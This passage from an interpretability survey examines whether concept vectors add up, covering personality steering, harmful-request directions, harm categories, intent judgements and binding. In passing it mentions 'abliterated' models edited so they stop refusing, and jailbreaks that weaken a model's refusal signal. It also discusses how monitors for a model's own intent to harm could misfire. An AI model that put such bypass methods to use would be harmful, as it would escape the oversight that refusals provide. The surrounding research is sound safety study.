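The vectors did not act independently under subtraction, which is a harder test. Subtracting the compassionate vector alone lowered compassion by 19.0 points, but subtracting it with the outgoing vector present lowered compassion by only 5.7 points. Feng and colleagues don't discuss this difference. The two sets of scores may come from separate runs, but they agree to within 1.3 points at the other three strengths, so separate runs probably don't explain a gap of more than 13 points.

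More likely, the outgoing vector also makes answers warmer. The compassion score is already near its maximum, so extra warmth would hardly show until something else lowered the score. The vectors could therefore add exactly even if their measured effects do not.

Safety training can also prevent a vector from having much effect. The "self-interested" vector raised its trait's score only from 7.7 to 12.6 at strength 1 and to 20.8 at strength 2, whereas the "careless" vector raised its trait's score from 2.8 to 83.8 at strength 1. Feng and colleagues attribute the resistance to the model's alignment. For the same reason, adding an intent vector and a harm vector might not make a chat model write about malice, even if their sum represented malice perfectly inside the model. Running the test on a model without safety training would help show whether the safety training or a failure of the vectors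 to add up was responsible.

The closest example of a joint concept comes from Feng and colleagues, whose system chooses a new mix of trait vectors for each reply. In one scenario, a food truck owner with a growing queue is invited to weekly meetings and should sound overwhelmed. None of the ten vectors represents being overwhelmed, so the system has to approximate it by combining traits, for example by reducing conscientiousness. Across 800 such scenarios and six models, a judge preferred steered replies over unsteered ones 73% to 91% of the time.

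So a combination of general traits can at least move replies toward a more specific state. But the comparison was only with unsteered replies, and it doesn't show whether, or by how much, a vector extracted directly from examples of overwhelmed people would have done better.

### When two traits cancel

Some pairs of vectors can't be added without weakening each other. *Stable and Explainable Personality Trait Evaluation in Large Language Models* (Ma, Zhang and Weng, 2026) proves a theorem about when this happens. The theorem covers adding the first trait's vector at strength 1 and the second's at strength λ, and the result depends on c, the cosine between the two vectors.

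- **If c is zero or positive,** both traits appear strongly once λ is at least slightly above 1 − c.
- **If c is negative,** no value of λ makes both traits appear strongly.

The reason is easiest to see with vectors of length one. The combined vector's dot product is 1 + λc with the first trait's vector and c + λ with the second's. Suppose a trait appears strongly when its dot product is at least 1. The second trait then requires λ to be at least 1 − c, which is less than 1 if c is positive. Adding the second vector also strengthens the first trait when c is positive and weakens it when c is negative. With c = −0.2, the second trait requires λ = 1.2, which lowers the first trait's dot product to 0.76.

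The negative result depends on keeping the first vector at strength 1. With c = −0.2, adding both vectors at strength 1.25 gives each trait a dot product of 1. Raising both strengths becomes impractical for near-opposites such as "optimistic" and "upset" in the emotion vectors described earlier. Their cosine is −0.83, so both strengths would have to be about 5.9.

Such large changes would probably violate the theorem's assumption that a trait's score is roughly proportional to movement along its vector. Ma and colleagues assume this only for small movements, with an error that grows with the square of the distance. They also assume that each vector alone produces a nearly maximal score for its trait, which was not true of the self-interested vector.

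The theorem concerns only whether both traits appear. In the earlier example with a separate malice axis, the sum of the intent and harm vectors was (1, 1, 0) and the direct vector was (1, 1, 5). Both have a dot product of 1 with the intent vector and 1 with the harm vector. The sum therefore fully meets the theorem's standard, even though its malice component is zero.

### Length, later layers and timing

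A summed vector and a directly extracted one may change behaviour differently even if the concepts do add up. The simplest reason is that the two vectors may differ in length. The sum of two perpendicular vectors of equal length is 41% longer than either one, and longer vectors usually have stronger effects.

Feng and colleagues report that adding the outgoing vector and subtracting the solitary one makes a model more outgoing than adding the outgoing vector alone. But the vectors for opposite traits had strongly negative cosines, so subtracting the solitary vector is much like adding more of the outgoing one. Doubling the outgoing vector alone raised its score from 85.0 to 97.7.

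A summed vector's length can also make it perform worse, because strong steering can ruin the text. Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues counted a setting as degenerate if it made the outputs more than twice as long as usual. These outputs were mostly repetitive nonsense. This happened in 58% of settings when they added plain average activations, in 30% when they first subtracted the average over random sentences, and in 13% when they blended a conceptor's output with the original activation.

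The model's later layers are another cause, because they are nonlinear. Adding a vector to itself shows how much this matters, because the vector arithmetic is then exact. If effects added too, doubling a vector would double the change in the score. In the PERSONA scores, the "nervous" vector raised nervousness by 32.6 points at strength 1 and 83.8 at strength 2, more than double. The "careless" vector raised carelessness by 81.0 points at strength 1 but only 93.4 at strength 2, partly because the score can't exceed 100.

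Researchers sometimes add the two vectors at different layers, which makes a comparison with a direct vector harder to interpret. If they add the intent vector at layer 10 and the harm vector at layer 20, the layers in between process the intent, and may change it, before the harm vector is added. The combination therefore isn't the sum of two vectors from one layer, and no single direct vector corresponds to it. This method may help get both traits into the output, but its success or failure is weak evidence about whether the vectors add.

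### What the scores measure

Personality researchers often give models questionnaires designed for people. Feng and colleagues note that a model's answers about itself often differ from how it behaves, so a model might agree that it is compassionate and still write cold replies. They therefore turned the items in a standard questionnaire into scenarios and had another model score the responses. Ma and colleagues add that small changes in a question's wording can shift the scores substantially.

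Ma and colleagues instead measure a trait from the model's activations. They compare the activation under a neutral prompt with those under prompts that encourage or discourage the trait, and calculate how far along the trait's vector the neutral one lies. This makes the scores more stable, but it would be circular as a test of steering. If researchers add a trait's vector at the layer where they take the measurement, the activation moves along that vector by exactly the amount they added. Adding two traits' vectors would therefore make both traits appear to increase even if the text didn't change.

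Scoring each trait separately can't detect whether the traits are connected. A judge would give the story about Mara's tea high scores for both deliberate action and harm. The multiple-choice format that Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues used could be adapted to test this. In one answer, Mara would scald Tom on purpose, and in another she would make the tea on purpose but scald him by accident. Both answers contain a deliberate act and an injury, so a preference for the first would be evidence that the vector represents intent to harm.

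### What norm-matched controls would add

Norm-matched controls, like those in the steering test described earlier, are vectors of equal length, so any difference in effect must come from direction. In the PERSONA test, a random vector of the same length could replace the compassionate one. If it changed the compassion score as much, the change would be a general side effect of pushing the activations further.

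Comparing the sum with the direct vector at a single matched length isn't enough, because shortening the sum also shortens its components. If researchers add two perpendicular vectors of equal length and shorten the sum to that length, each component's strength falls to 0.71. For the nervous vector, linear interpolation between the scores at strengths 0 and 1 gives a nervousness of about 36 at 0.71, compared with 45.6 at full strength. The sum could therefore seem to lose both traits when it is only too weak to show either clearly. A direct vector of the same length might not have this problem, since it can also contain an interaction between the concepts that affects the output.

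Testing each vector at several lengths would distinguish these cases. If the sum has the same effects as the direct vector but only at a greater length, it is a weaker version of the joint concept. If it produces deliberate acts and injuries at every length but rarely connects them, it lacks something the direct vector contains.

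## What do models represent for harm and for intent?

Adding an intent vector to a harm vector is informative only if each vector represents the concept it is named after. Researchers have extracted many harm vectors, mostly from requests to chatbots, but hardly any intent vectors. Some researchers label their harm vectors "harmful intent", although their data don't separate intent from harm.

### Harmful requests in twelve models

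Llorente-Saguer (2026), in *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams*, looked for a harmful-intent direction in 12 small models from four families. Each family had three versions: one before chat training, one after it, and one "abliterated", meaning that someone had edited the weights to stop the model refusing. The harmful examples were 100 direct requests for help with harmful acts from the AdvBench dataset, and the harmless ones were 100 everyday instructions from the Alpaca dataset.

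The two collections differ in punctuation as well as harm. Every AdvBench request ends with a full stop and almost no Alpaca instruction does, so a classifier that uses only the final punctuation separates them with an AUROC above 0.99. Llorente-Saguer removed this punctuation, then reduced each prompt to one vector by taking the largest value of each activation entry across all tokens (max pooling).

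The difference in means had an average AUROC of 0.975, and a direction tuned to maximise the AUROC reached 0.982. A randomly chosen harmful request therefore scored higher than a randomly chosen harmless one about 98% of the time. Random directions, each with its sign chosen to favour harmful requests, scored between 0.54 and 0.74, so an AUROC of 0.7 could arise by chance. On a stricter test, which allows only 1% of harmless requests to be flagged, the tuned direction caught 80% of harmful requests and the difference in means caught 71%.

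Llorente-Saguer also tested the tuned directions on datasets that were not used to fit them, including two more sets of harmful requests and XSTest, a set of harmless requests that look harmful.

| Harmful requests from | AUROC against Alpaca | AUROC against XSTest |
|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 0.992 | 0.998 |
| HarmBench | 0.961 | 0.979 |
| JailbreakBench | 0.962 | 0.975 |

The directions usually transferred between versions of a model too. The exception was Gemma, where chat training rotated the difference in means by 73 degrees. When Llorente-Saguer applied the direction from before chat training to the chat version, it detected only 18% of harmful requests at the strict threshold, compared with 75% for the chat version's own direction.

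Llorente-Saguer also found a wide angle between directions from the same model. In the four chat models, the max-pooled direction and one from the last token of the whole input were about 73 degrees apart on average, a cosine of 0.30. Both had an AUROC of 0.99 on the kind of activation they came from, and they averaged 0.98 and 0.94 on the other kind. So a low cosine between a sum and one good detector doesn't mean that the sum detects badly.

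Max pooling is also a poor choice for testing addition, because it can create an interaction that exists at no token. Suppose intent raises one activation entry from 0 to 1 at an early token, and harm raises the same entry from 0 to 1 at a later token. The effects add exactly at every token. But the maximum over tokens is 1 with intent alone, 1 with harm alone, and 1 with both, where addition would predict 2. The pooled vectors therefore have an interaction of −1.

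### What "harmful intent" refers to

In this study, harmful intent is a property of a user's request, not the model's own aim or the state of mind of a character such as Mara in the poisoning stories. The data contain no requests that would cause harm by accident, such as one from someone who wants a cleaner bathroom and asks how to mix bleach with ammonia.

Without such requests, the vector's place in the two-by-two grid is unclear. If we count every instruction as intentional, because users mean to get what they ask for, the difference in means is roughly m11 − m10, the harm vector plus the interaction vector. If we count ordinary instructions as having no relevant intent, the difference is roughly m11 − m00, the direct vector. Both differences include the interaction, and we can't separate the interaction from the rest with these data.

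*Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (2026) uses "harmful intent" in the same sense. It measures how far activations lie along a harm direction computed separately for each layer. The average rose steadily from layer 8 to layer 32 for harmful prompts and stayed near zero for harmless ones. According to the paper, this is because early layers represent the surface of the text and later ones resolve what the user wants. The directions were stable, with cosines above 0.97 between random splits of the data. But a vector for dangerous topics, rather than intent, could be just as stable, and activations could also lie further along it in later layers, partly because they tend to get longer there.

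In *The Entanglement Wall*, Schwarz (2026) tested how much of a harm vector reflects the topic of a request. Schwarz adapted Llorente-Saguer's difference in means to five models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, again fitting it to AdvBench and Alpaca. The test used pairs of requests with the same topic and a similar form, one harmful and one legitimate. For example, deploying malware and analysing it after an attack involve much the same vocabulary.

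The AUROC fell from at least 0.996 on the broad data to between 0.70 and 0.86 on the main set of 70 pairs. The harmful request still scored higher than its partner in 83% to 93% of pairs, but scores varied so much between topics that a single threshold worked badly. Thresholds set to catch about 95% of AdvBench requests also flagged 69% to 99% of the legitimate requests in the pairs, including 69 of 70 in one Llama model.

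Classifiers that used only the words of the requests also got worse on the matched pairs, so vocabulary probably helps separate harmful from harmless requests in the broad data. Probes trained on matched pairs recovered the finer distinction in all three models where Schwarz tried this, so the activations contain it. A harm vector from AdvBench and Alpaca doesn't point mainly in the direction of that distinction.

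Schwarz writes the correct label for a request as a function of its text, the user's intent and the context, such as whether the user has authorisation, without assuming that these contributions add. The experiment varies only the action that the text asks for, because nobody can check the actual intent behind an invented request. The legitimate requests are also deliberate, so the experiment is closer to comparing harmful requests with harmless ones than intentional acts with accidental ones.

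### Harmfulness and refusal

A chat model might react to a harmful request by representing the harm, by preparing to refuse, or both. Zhao and colleagues found harmfulness mainly at the last token of the instruction and refusal at the end of the formatting tokens that follow. When they deleted those formatting tokens, the three models' refusal rates on harmful instructions fell from 96–100% to 59–85%.

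Harmful instructions that the models wrongly accepted still grouped with the other harmful ones at the instruction's last token. Zhao and colleagues also found that some jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards) weaken the refusal signal without removing the harmfulness signal. Training a model to accept harmful instructions barely changed its representation of harmfulness. Llorente-Saguer's results are consistent with this, since the abliterated models' AUROCs were within 0.003 of the ordinary chat models'.

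Results are less consistent on how useful this representation is as a detector. Latent Guard did at least as well as Llama Guard 3 8B in Zhao and colleagues' tests, but it did worse in Llorente-Saguer's, with an AUROC of 0.959 against Llama Guard's 0.994. These results may not conflict, because Zhao and colleagues compared the detectors on jailbreaks, while Llorente-Saguer used plainly worded requests.

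Refusal could also distort a test of intent to harm. Suppose a chat model produces a refusal signal when it reads about a deliberate poisoning, but not when it reads about a planned gift or an accident. That signal would appear only in the m11 cell, and a researcher would measure it as part of the interaction vector even if the vectors for intent and harm added exactly. Recording activations before the formatting tokens or repeating the test on a model without chat training would reduce this risk.

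### One kind of harm or many?

Harm can be of different kinds, such as violence, fraud and invasion of privacy. In *Death by a Thousand Directions*, Shah, Angeline and colleagues (2025) trained linear probes on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, one for each of 55 kinds of harm. They trained each probe to distinguish 10 harmful prompts from 10 Alpaca prompts.

They then calculated the effective rank of the 55 probe vectors, which is the number of perpendicular directions needed to capture a given share of the vectors' total squared length. One direction was enough to capture 95% in every layer except the second-to-last. If the vectors are equally long, a typical pair in those layers must have a cosine of about 0.95.

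The 55 probe vectors can have an effective rank of one even if every kind of harm has its own direction. All the probes separate harmful questions from Alpaca instructions, so any general difference between these two kinds of text appears in every vector. Suppose each vector consists of a shared part of length 5 and a private part of length 1, with all these parts perpendicular. The shared direction then holds 25/26 of the squared length, or 96%, and the effective rank is one. Shah and colleagues didn't subtract the average probe vector first, which would have removed most of the shared part.

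Other results in the study suggest that one direction isn't enough. When Shah and colleagues removed each probe's direction from the activations and trained new probes, the new probes were also highly accurate. Removing all 55 directions while the model ran raised the share of safe responses to harmful prompts only from 89% to 91%, and removing just the dominant direction had the same effect. Steering away from harm along the dominant direction was more effective, cutting the success rate of one automated jailbreak method from 94% to 50%.

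In 2026, Maruyama and Pace tracked how Olmo 3 7B, an open model, represented seven kinds of harm at 39 stages of its training. At each stage they computed a difference-in-means vector for each kind from 1,000 harmful prompts and 1,000 Alpaca prompts. The vectors for violence, non-violent crime, financial crime, and drugs and weapons stayed fairly close together. The vector for privacy violations stayed furthest from the rest, and those for hate speech and discrimination lay in between. Zhao and colleagues likewise found that harmfulness directions differ between kinds of harm, more than refusal directions do.

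Some of this pattern was present before training, when the model's weights were still random. The model could also detect harm at that point, with AUROCs around 0.9. Wording is the likely cause, as it was for the untrained BERT model described earlier. When Maruyama and Pace had a language model reword the test prompts, some of the early AUROCs dropped to between 0.6 and 0.8. They came close to chance only on a test where the harmless prompts were edited copies of the harmful ones.

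Adding the vectors from later stages to the finished chat model also raised its refusal rate, in some cases to nearly 100%, but subtracting them lowered the rate only modestly from its normal 31%. This fits Zhao and colleagues' account, in which harmfulness contributes to refusal but is distinct from it.

### Why an average of harms is not a test of addition

Maruyama and Pace also extracted a vector for harm in general, from a balanced mixture of the seven kinds. Such vectors create a trap for anyone interested in addition. Let m₁ to m₇ be the average activations for the seven kinds, and b the average for one set of harmless prompts. If the general vector comes from an equal mixture of the same samples, compared with the same harmless set, it is

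(m₁ + m₂ + … + m₇)/7 − b = [(m₁ − b) + (m₂ − b) + … + (m₇ − b)]/7.

The right-hand side is the average of the seven category vectors, so their sum has a cosine of exactly 1 with the general vector. This follows from how averages work. The cosine would be the same in an untrained model, or if someone had sorted the prompts into seven groups at random, so it isn't evidence that the model's concepts add up.

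Maruyama and Pace compare the general vector with each category's vector, and don't claim that harms add up. The identity still affects their comparison. Seven perpendicular vectors of equal length would each have a cosine of 0.38 with their average, even though their cosines with each other are zero. The choice of categories also affects the results. If four categories share the same vector and a fifth is perpendicular and equally long, the average has a cosine of 0.97 with each of the four and 0.24 with the fifth. Privacy may look distant from general harm partly because the list contains several kinds of crime and only one kind of privacy violation.

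The general vector represents "any of these harms", whereas intent to harm requires two things at once. To see the difference, suppose a researcher mixes planned gifts and accidental poisonings in equal numbers and compares them with accidental kindnesses. The resulting vector is

(m10 + m01)/2 − m00 = (intent vector + harm vector)/2.

It points in exactly the same direction as the sum, although none of the stories contains a deliberate harm. The interaction vector in the earlier worked example, (0, 0, 2), cannot be recovered from this mixture.

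### Judging what a character intended

The closest work on intention is *Analysing Moral Bias in Finetuned LLMs through Mechanistic Interpretability* (Raimondi, Dalbagno and Gabbrielli, 2025), which tests three open models for a human bias called the Knobe effect. People are more likely to call a side effect intentional if it is harmful than if it is helpful, even when the person responsible had the same intention in both cases. In one of the paper's 80 scenarios, Bill releases a gadget to meet a deadline, knowing that it will kill babies and not caring. The model rates from 0 to 10 how intentionally Bill caused the deaths.

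| Model | Harmful, before chat training | Helpful, before chat training | Harmful, after | Helpful, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5.59 | 5.35 | 8.15 | 6.55 |
| Mistral-7B | 3.61 | 3.55 | 8.06 | 6.39 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 4.76 | 4.25 | 9.92 | 6.09 |

For comparison, 22 people who rated 20 of the scenarios gave averages of 7.62 for harmful side effects and 4.47 for helpful ones. Raimondi and colleagues conclude that chat training introduces the bias. The models without chat training may instead have often picked numbers without regard to the scenario, which would also give similar averages for harmful and helpful side effects.

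They then compared average activations for harmful and helpful side effects. The differences were small before chat training and largest in the middle-to-late layers after it. When they replaced the chat model's activations at one well-chosen layer with those from the model before chat training, the gap in ratings fell to 0.03 or less. This replacement also discards everything the chat model computed in earlier layers, so it shows that the bias has arisen by that layer but not which layer produces it. They nonetheless describe the bias as localised in particular layers.

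None of this yields an intent vector. The agent's intention is the same in both sets of scenarios, so the difference in activations reflects the change from benefit to harm. Raimondi and colleagues also took the absolute value of each entry in that difference, which discards the vector's direction.

The bias could still matter for a monitor. Suppose the intent vector is (2, 0, 0) and the harm vector is (1, 3, 0), so that harm alone raises the intent reading. Addition can still be exact, with a direct vector of (3, 3, 0). But an average accident would have an intent reading of 1, and an accident twice as harmful would have a reading of 2, the same as a harmless deliberate act. A monitor could then flag severe accidents even if it used separate thresholds for intent and harm. The scenarios don't show whether harm raises the intent reading in accidents, because their agents always know what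 their actions will cause.

*Procedural Dilemma Generation for Evaluating Moral Reasoning in Humans and Language Models* (2024) comes closer to varying intention itself. In its scenarios, a mild harm is either the means to a good end or only a side effect. Claude-2, like the human participants, rated intention higher when the harm was a means and the agent could have avoided it. But the experiment used only ten scenarios and recorded ratings, not activations.

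Researchers testing whether a blame vector explains the interaction between intent and harm would have to choose its layer carefully. *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* (2026) tracks good-or-bad judgements through the layers of several model families. In the Llama and Qwen models, the judgement reached half its final strength 60% to 90% of the way through the network, and in the Gemma models it came late. It did not come consistently earlier or later for moral examples than for merely descriptive ones. A vector from a middle layer could therefore miss the judgement, and one from a late layer might represent good-or-bad judgements in general instead of blame.

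### Which contrasts researchers have measured

The next table shows what changes in each study and what stays roughly fixed.

| Study | What changes | What stays fixed | What researchers recorded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llorente-Saguer | Harm, purpose, topic and wording together | Each text is an instruction | Activations |
| Schwarz | The action that the user requests | Topic and form of the request | Activations |
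| Raimondi and colleagues | Whether a side effect is harmful or helpful | The agent's knowledge and indifference | Ratings and activations |
| *Procedural Dilemma Generation* | Whether harm is a means or a side effect, and avoidable or not | The harm is mild | Ratings |

None of these studies varies intent and harm independently while recording activations, so none provides all four averages for the grid. No published study appears to extract a vector from intended and accidental versions of the same harm, or to compare the sum of intent and harm vectors with a directly extracted vector. Researchers have studied probes for intention much less than probes for harmful requests, and some relevant work may exist under other names.

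### A model's own intent

Monitoring a model for intent to harm somebody would require a vector for the model's own intent. Harmful requests and stories about Mara don't provide one. Monitoring would also require labelled examples, and a model's statements about its aims are not reliable labels.

*Evaluating Language Model Character Traits* (2024) defines intent in terms of behaviour. Roughly, a system intended an outcome if it changes its behaviour once the outcome is guaranteed anyway. For example, a user reports a heart attack and GPT-4 tells them to call an ambulance. If GPT-4 gives different advice when the user adds that an ambulance is already on its way, then it intended the user to call one.

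The same test could separate deliberate harm from mistakes. Suppose a model recommends a dangerous dose of a drug. Researchers could repeat the conversation, adding that the patient will be poisoned whatever the model recommends. A model that was trying to poison the patient would no longer have that reason to recommend the dose, while one that was wrong about the safe amount would probably recommend it again. Conversations sorted this way could provide examples of deliberate and accidental harm caused by the model itself, but no published study appears to have extracted an intent vector from them.

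## When does addition fail, and what replaces it?

Addition fails when the meaning of a combination depends on how its parts are connected, because a sum doesn't record those connections. "Ana means to hurt Ben, who means to help her" and "Ben means to hurt Ana, who means to help him" involve the same two people and the same two aims, so the vectors for these four concepts have the same sum in both cases. The missing information about who has which aim is called binding. A model can include it by transforming each vector according to its role before adding, and researchers have found signs of this in simple sentences.

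Representing intent to harm requires binding the intention to the injury, even when only one person acts. In the earlier story, Mara deliberately brews Tom's tea and then accidentally scalds him. That story and an assault both contain an intention and an injury, so adding the vectors for intention and injury doesn't separate the two cases.

### A matrix for each role

Wattenberg and Viégas (2024), in *Relational Composition in Neural Networks*, survey the ways in which a network might represent such connections. One remedy is to multiply each vector by a matrix that depends on its role:

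r = Ax + By.

If x is Ana's aim and y is Ben's, swapping their aims changes r because A and B are different matrices. If both matrices are random rotations, the vector for "hurt" as Ana's aim is nearly perpendicular to the vector for "hurt" as Ben's aim, and later layers can read each one with its own dot product. But the model must then store two directions for every concept, which makes the readings less accurate.

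Attention heads could do this, since they multiply each vector they pass between tokens by a matrix. Wattenberg and Viégas call the resemblance suggestive but inexact, partly because each head transmits only a small part of the vector. Baroni and Zamparelli's method with one pair of matrices also had this form, and it did worse than plain addition on phrases.

If attention heads bind concepts in this way, one concept could have several vectors. Suppose a layer copies information about each word to the next token through a matrix A. A harmful word then contributes a vector h at its own token and Ah at the next one. Wattenberg and Viégas call such duplicates echoes. A detector trained on many tokens might use h + Ah, while one trained only on the last token might use Ah. But if the model's output depends mainly on h, subtracting Ah could be a poor way to make the text less harmful. Wattenberg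 and Viégas conjecture that echoes may explain why the best vector for detecting a concept is often not the best one for steering.

Echoes could also affect a test of addition. An intent vector extracted from stories that reveal the intention in the first sentence might differ from one extracted from stories that reveal it in the last sentence, even if researchers record the activations at the final full stop in both cases.

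### Tensor products

Another remedy is the outer product, or tensor product, which multiplies every entry of one vector by every entry of the other. In a tensor product representation, the content is called the filler, and the position it occupies is called the role.

Let the fillers be hurt = (1, 0) and help = (0, 1), and the roles be Ana's aim = (1, 0) and Ben's aim = (0, 1). Binding "hurt" to Ana's aim gives a grid of four numbers with a single 1, and so does binding "help" to Ben's aim. The sum of the two grids represents the whole situation.

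| | Ana's aim | Ben's aim |
|---|---|---|
| **Hurt** | 1 | 0 |
| **Help** | 0 | 1 |

Read column by column, the grid is the vector (1, 0, 0, 1). If Ben is the one who means to hurt, the vector is (0, 1, 1, 0), which is perpendicular to the first. To recover Ana's aim, we multiply the grid by the vector for her role, which gives the first column, (1, 0), or "hurt". The method also works when the role vectors aren't perpendicular, as long as none of them is a weighted sum of the others.

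A grid made from two vectors with 4,000 entries each would contain 16 million numbers, so a model would have to compress it. The number of possible features also grows, from m concepts to m² pairs. Wattenberg and Viégas point out that many pairs, such as "inspiring architecture", would be too rare for researchers to find. Intent to harm might be similarly rare among examples of a model's own intentions.

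One compact alternative is to multiply the vectors entry by entry. In *Hyperdimensional Probe*, Bronzini, Nicolini and colleagues (2025) do this with long vectors of 1s and −1s, for instance to bind "USA" to "dollar", and then add up the bound pairs. Suppose intent is (1, 1, −1, −1) and harm is (1, −1, 1, −1). Their product is (1, −1, −1, 1), and multiplying this by the harm vector again gives back the intent vector exactly. The sum of intent and harm is (2, 0, 0, −2), which has a cosine of 0 with the product. A model that bound concepts this way would completely fail a test of addition, even though both concepts could be recovered.

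There is little evidence that transformers use this kind of multiplication. Bronzini and colleagues train a separate network to translate a language model's activations into such codes, so the codes don't have to match the model's own format. Wattenberg and Viégas describe largely negative findings for methods based on tensor products in CLIP and some positive ones in recurrent networks, an older kind of model that reads text one token at a time.

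### Labels that tokens share

A model can also leave the parts at separate tokens and record which ones belong together. Wattenberg and Viégas describe work by Feng and Steinhardt, who found that some transformers seem to use a small subspace of the residual stream for labels. Two tokens belong together if their vectors are similar within that subspace, much like database records that share an ID. A token could instead contain the position of the token it relates to.

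These labels only need to differ within a text, so they could be practically random from one text to the next. If so, a difference in means would average them out. The sum and the direct vector could then have a cosine of 1, and neither would contain any information about who intends what. A monitor would have to compare the labels at two tokens of the same text to find out whether the person who intends something also causes the harm.

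### How well do tensor products fit language models?

The most direct evidence comes from Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*. They generated 29,645 sentences of the form "the actor will see the chef", using 77 occupations and five verbs. They then fitted the formula

activation ≈ W × (actor ⊗ subject + see ⊗ verb + chef ⊗ object) + b

to 80% of the sentences and tested it on sentences left out of the fitting. Here ⊗ is the tensor product, W is a matrix that compresses the grid to the size of the activation, and b is a constant vector. The training procedure chose W, b and all the filler and role vectors.

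In three embedding models, the formula explained 90% to 94% of the variance in the sentence vectors. In three language models (Qwen3-8B, OLMo-2-13B and GPT-OSS-20B), it explained 64% to 74% of the variance in the last layer's activations at the full stop. Zhang and McCoy suggest that the fit is worse in the language models because they were not trained to represent whole sentences in these activations.

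These percentages also measure how well addition works, because if we multiply out the brackets, the prediction is the sum of one fixed vector for "actor" as subject, one for "see" as verb, one for "chef" as object, and the constant. The unexplained 26% to 36% in the language models must therefore come from interactions between the words or from an imperfect fit.

The formula also explains why analogies work. If we change the subject from "actor" to "judge", every other term cancels, and the activation moves by

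W × ((judge − actor) ⊗ subject).

This expression doesn't include the verb or the object, so the displacement is the same for "the actor will see the chef" as for "the actor will help the nurse". These two sentences and their versions with the new subject therefore form a parallelogram. In the embedding model ModernBERT, the actual displacements for the same change of subject had an average pairwise cosine of 0.89. Zhang and McCoy also found that applying the predicted displacement while a language model ran had almost exactly the same effect on its answers as copying in the real activation.

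Changing the object from "actor" to "judge" moves the activation by W × ((judge − actor) ⊗ object), which can point in a completely different direction from the same change to the subject. So addition can work perfectly for swaps within one role and still fail when a concept moves to another role. The plain word vectors for "the actor will see the judge" and "the judge will see the actor" have the same sum, but the formula gives the two sentences different activations.

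A linear probe can miss this kind of additive structure, so a failed probe isn't strong evidence against addition. Zhang and McCoy trained small recurrent networks to reverse sequences of six numbers. Probes identified the first number correctly 59% of the time in one network and 66% in another. Yet when the researchers replaced the activations with the additive formula's predictions, both networks still produced more than 99.9% of the sequences correctly.

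### Harm as an aim and harm as an outcome

Harm can also fill two roles, what somebody wants or what actually happens. Suppose a model has a separate entry for each combination of role and content, and represents the stories about Mara, the honey and the rat poison as follows.

| Story | Kindness as aim | Harm as aim | Kindness as outcome | Harm as outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accidental kindness (m00) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
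| Planned gift (m10) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Accidental poisoning (m01) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Deliberate poisoning (m11) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Every story here is a sum of its bound parts, but the intent and harm vectors don't add up to the direct vector. The intent vector is (1, 0, 0, 0) and the harm vector is (0, 0, −1, 1), so their sum is (1, 0, −1, 1). The direct vector is (0, 1, −1, 1), and its cosine with the sum is 0.67. Its cosine with the harm vector alone is higher, at 0.82, because the intent vector comes from a kind intention and has no component for a malicious one. The interaction vector, which is the direct vector minus the sum, is (−1, 1, 0, 0). Adding it replaces kindness with harm as Mara's aim.

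Replacing honey with a neutral ingredient wouldn't solve the problem, because the intent vector would then contain a neutral aim. A real model may also have a general signal for deliberate action, which would add normally and raise the cosine.

Multiplying by a matrix might work where addition fails. For acts such as theft, rescue and insult, researchers could extract an outcome vector from stories in which the act happens by accident and an aim vector from stories in which someone tries and fails. They could then fit a single matrix that maps each outcome vector to its aim vector, and apply it to the vector for accidental harm. If the tensor product formula holds, the result should be close to the vector for intent to harm, without needing any examples of that intent.

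Zhang and McCoy ran a similar test with occupations. They removed all sentences with seven particular occupations as subject, and all those with seven others as object, then fitted the formula to the rest. For the embedding models, the formula explained an average of 95.1% of the variance on the removed sentences, compared with 97.3% on other new sentences. This is encouraging, but the unexplained variance still grew from 2.7% to 4.9%, and most of each removed sentence was familiar from the sentences used for fitting. Zhang and McCoy don't explain why the formula did better on both sets than in the main experiment, where it explained an average of 92%. They didn't report this test for the language models.

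### When two concepts overlap

Two concepts may also interfere because their vectors overlap. Some overlap is unavoidable in superposition, where a model stores more concepts than it has dimensions. The overlap usually causes little trouble, because any one text involves only a few of the concepts and most pairs of vectors are nearly perpendicular.

Overlap between two concept vectors makes the concepts harder to read, but it doesn't stop them from adding up. Suppose intent is (1, 0) and harm is (0.6, 0.8), so their cosine is 0.6. A deliberate but harmless act then has a harm reading of 0.6 because of interference. But if the model represents deliberate harm as (1.6, 0.8), that is exactly the sum of the two vectors.

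A later layer can correct for the overlap by taking the dot product with (0, 1.25), which gives 0 for intent and 1 for harm. This also multiplies any noise along the second axis by 1.25. If the two vectors had a cosine of 0.95, the factor would be 3.2. Noise can therefore make a model often confuse similar concepts that it could otherwise separate perfectly.

*Adversarial Concept Search* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses this idea to predict which combinations of concepts a model will get wrong. For each feature involved in a task, the method adds up the absolute values of its cosines with all the others and divides by the number of features. The highest result is the interference score. With two vectors, the score is half the absolute value of their cosine, or 0.3 in the example above.

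They tested the score in three settings.

- **Artificial commands.** They trained small transformers to carry out commands built from words such as "jump", "left" and "twice". Accuracy was lower on commands whose words had more interference. This held in every model that neither failed almost completely nor answered almost everything correctly.
- **Two-step questions.** To give the birth year of the author of *1984*, a model has to identify George Orwell and then recall when he was born. Lu and colleagues used only questions for which the model could answer both steps separately. They grouped the questions by interference score, and in Llama-3.2-3B the groups' scores had a correlation of −0.855 with their accuracy.
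- **Facts in other languages.** They compared the activation for an English question with a set of directions typical of another language. More interference predicted more errors in nearly every case. The exception was Chinese in a Qwen model, possibly because Qwen can represent facts directly in Chinese.

The models therefore combined nearly perpendicular concepts fairly reliably and did worse on those that overlapped. Grouping the questions makes the correlation look stronger than it would be for individual questions. The results are still useful because Lu and colleagues can estimate the score without writing or testing questions that combine the concepts.

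The interference score predicts mistakes on a task, but it doesn't predict the cosine between a sum and a direct vector. In the example with the separate malice axis, intent and harm were perpendicular, so their interference score was zero, but the cosine between their sum and the direct vector was only 0.27. In the example above, the score is 0.3 and addition is exact. Adding two concepts also doesn't answer a two-step question, because the second step depends on the result of the first.

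### The cylindrical hypothesis about steering

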